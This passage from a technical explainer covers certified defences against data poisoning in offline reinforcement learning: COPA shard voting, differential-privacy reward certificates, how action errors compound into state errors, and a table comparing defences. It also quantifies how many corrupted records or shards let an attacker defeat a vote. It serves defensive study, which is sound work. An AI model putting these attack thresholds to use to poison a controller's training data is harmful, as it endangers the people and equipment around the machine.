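The defences so far rely on tests or on assumptions about how the attacker behaves. A *certificate* is a computed guarantee that holds for every attack up to a stated size, including attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the stored trajectories into shards, trains a separate policy on each shard and has the policies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a shard based only on that trajectory's contents, so altering one trajectory can't move any others. Adding or removing a trajectory therefore affects only one policy, but replacing a trajectory can affect two, because the new one may belong to a different shard.

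Suppose 21 policies vote 15 to 6 to brake. An attacker who corrupts four shards can change at most four votes, which at worst leaves 11 to 10 for braking. A fifth corrupted shard could reverse the decision. In general, a decision is safe if the vote margin is more than twice the number of corrupted shards. The decision to brake is safe against four added or removed trajectories, or two replaced ones.

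COPA covers only discrete actions. With continuous actions, 21 policies will almost never choose exactly the same force, so counting votes for each action doesn't work. An engineer could instead use the median, the 11th output in order of size. An attacker who controls four shards can move up to four outputs from one side of the median to the other, so the poisoned median lies between the 7th and the 15th clean outputs.

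This guarantee is stronger when the policies agree more closely. If the 7th and 15th outputs are −1.05 and −0.95, the attacker can barely change the braking force, but if they are −1.5 and −0.2, the attacker can turn firm braking into almost none. The discrete guarantee corresponds to the case where 15 outputs are identical, which makes the 7th and 15th the same. The interval between these two outputs is likely to be widest in rare situations, such as the approach to one loading bay, because each policy has seen only a few examples of them.

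Machines with several motors add a further problem, because taking the median for each motor separately can produce a combination of actions that no policy chose. For example, if three policies choose the action pairs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2), the medians give (1, 1).

COPA also certifies a minimum total reward by following every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause. This method requires a deterministic environment, and it can't work directly with continuous actions because each step would have infinitely many branches.

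### Certifying the expected reward

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the reward certificate to continuous actions and random environments. They borrow from *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one record can affect a result. During training, they cap the influence of each record or trajectory on an update and add random noise. If total rewards lie between 0 and b, then

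expected reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−ε) · (J − bδ)

J is the expected reward without poisoning. ε and δ limit how much the attack can change the probabilities of the policies that training might produce, and they grow with the number of changed records. For example, if J = 87, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the certified minimum is 52.7. A second version of the bound uses a different measure of privacy and gives stronger guarantees in the paper's experiments.

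On HalfCheetah, which has continuous actions, the average reward was 96.5 without noise and 87.0 at the middle of three noise levels. The table compares the certified minimum at that level with the results of two attacks on the rewards.

| Trajectories poisoned | Certified minimum | Reward with random false rewards | Reward with reversed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

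The gap doesn't show how cautious the certificate is, because it also covers false states and actions, which these attacks didn't use.

Liu and colleagues report that on Freeway, an Atari game, their method certifies a performance loss of less than half with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The 0.008% is probably a misprint for 0.8%, because 0.008% of the dataset's 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory. If so, the improvement is about ninefold rather than nine-hundredfold.

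Percentages of trajectories also overstate the defence's strength if the attacker can edit single records. For the same certified reward, the method tolerates only about ten times as many changed records as changed trajectories. On HalfCheetah, this suggests that it tolerates about 2,000 changed records out of 2 million, or 0.1%, for the certified minimum of 48.8. The warehouse contractor can edit 1% of records. If each trip lasts five minutes, a week has 960 trips, and the contractor's 28,800 edits are enough to change 30 records in every trip. This would corrupt all 21 shards, so the vote would no longer provide any guarantee.

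The certificate covers the average reward over many training runs, so the single policy an operator installs may do worse. It also does little to rule out rare accidents. In the earlier example, a collision on one trip in 50 lowered the average reward by only 2%, while a certificate of 48.8 would allow a 44% drop from the clean policy's 87.0.

Liu and colleagues also certify individual actions, but only discrete ones. The inequality they use holds for any set of policies, so an engineer could apply it to a range of continuous actions. For example, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, if 95% of cleanly trained policies brake hard enough at the bay, at least 78% of poisoned ones would too. This bound applies directly to the behaviour that matters, although a fleet operator would hardly accept 78%.

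### From a limit on the action to a limit on the state

Suppose a certificate did limit the error in a continuous action to 0.1. The machine could still end up far from where it should be, because each wrong action shifts the state from which the next one starts. Take a machine with one state whose deviation from the target shrinks by a factor f at each step under the clean controller. If each unit of action moves the next state by one unit, the largest possible state error follows

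next error = f · current error + 0.1

and approaches 0.1/(1 − f).

| Factor f | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 6.3 | 10 |

The factor of 0.41 belongs to the optimal controller for the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u. If the vehicle has to stay within 0.5 of its path, an action error of 0.1 is acceptable in that loop, but in the slow loop the error would have to stay below 0.005. The limit on the action error must also hold in every state that the poisoned machine reaches, including states that a clean one never visits. An engineer therefore needs both the certificate and a model of the closed loop that doesn't come from the suspect data.

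### Coverage of each defence

| Defence | Access points covered | Attackers who know of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing costs | Cost signal and stored costs, if the cost formula is known | No trial needed for false costs alone; falsifying states as well defeats it |
| Residual and CUSUM tests | Sensor readings, stored dataset, fine-tuning buffer; actuator commands if the log differs from what the machine did | Russo tested an attack built to pass residual tests, and it did; Hu and colleagues didn't adapt SWAAP to CUSUM |
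| Trimmed fitting | Sensor readings, stored dataset, fine-tuning buffer | Not tested by Hu and colleagues |
| Minimising absolute residuals | Actuator commands and other pushes on the machine | The proof covers attackers who choose the size of each push but not its timing |
| Robust IQL, with or without Xu and Chen's change | Stored dataset | Not tested |
| Weighted cloning | Stored dataset; fine-tuning buffer if trusted records exist | Not tested |
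| Training against attackers | Cost signal | Tested, including attackers that adapt |
| Voting (COPA) | Stored dataset, including sensor tampering during collection; discrete actions only | Covered by the proof, up to the stated number of trajectories |
| Training with noise | Stored dataset, including sensor tampering during collection | Covered by the proof, up to the stated number of records or trajectories |

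None of these defences deals with a tampered simulator that supplies all the training data, because there are no clean records to compare with. The operator needs a trusted copy of the simulator. Replaying a training run's commands in that copy, with the same starting states and random numbers, would show any steps at which the suspect simulator did not carry out the commands, as in Rathbun and colleagues' attack.
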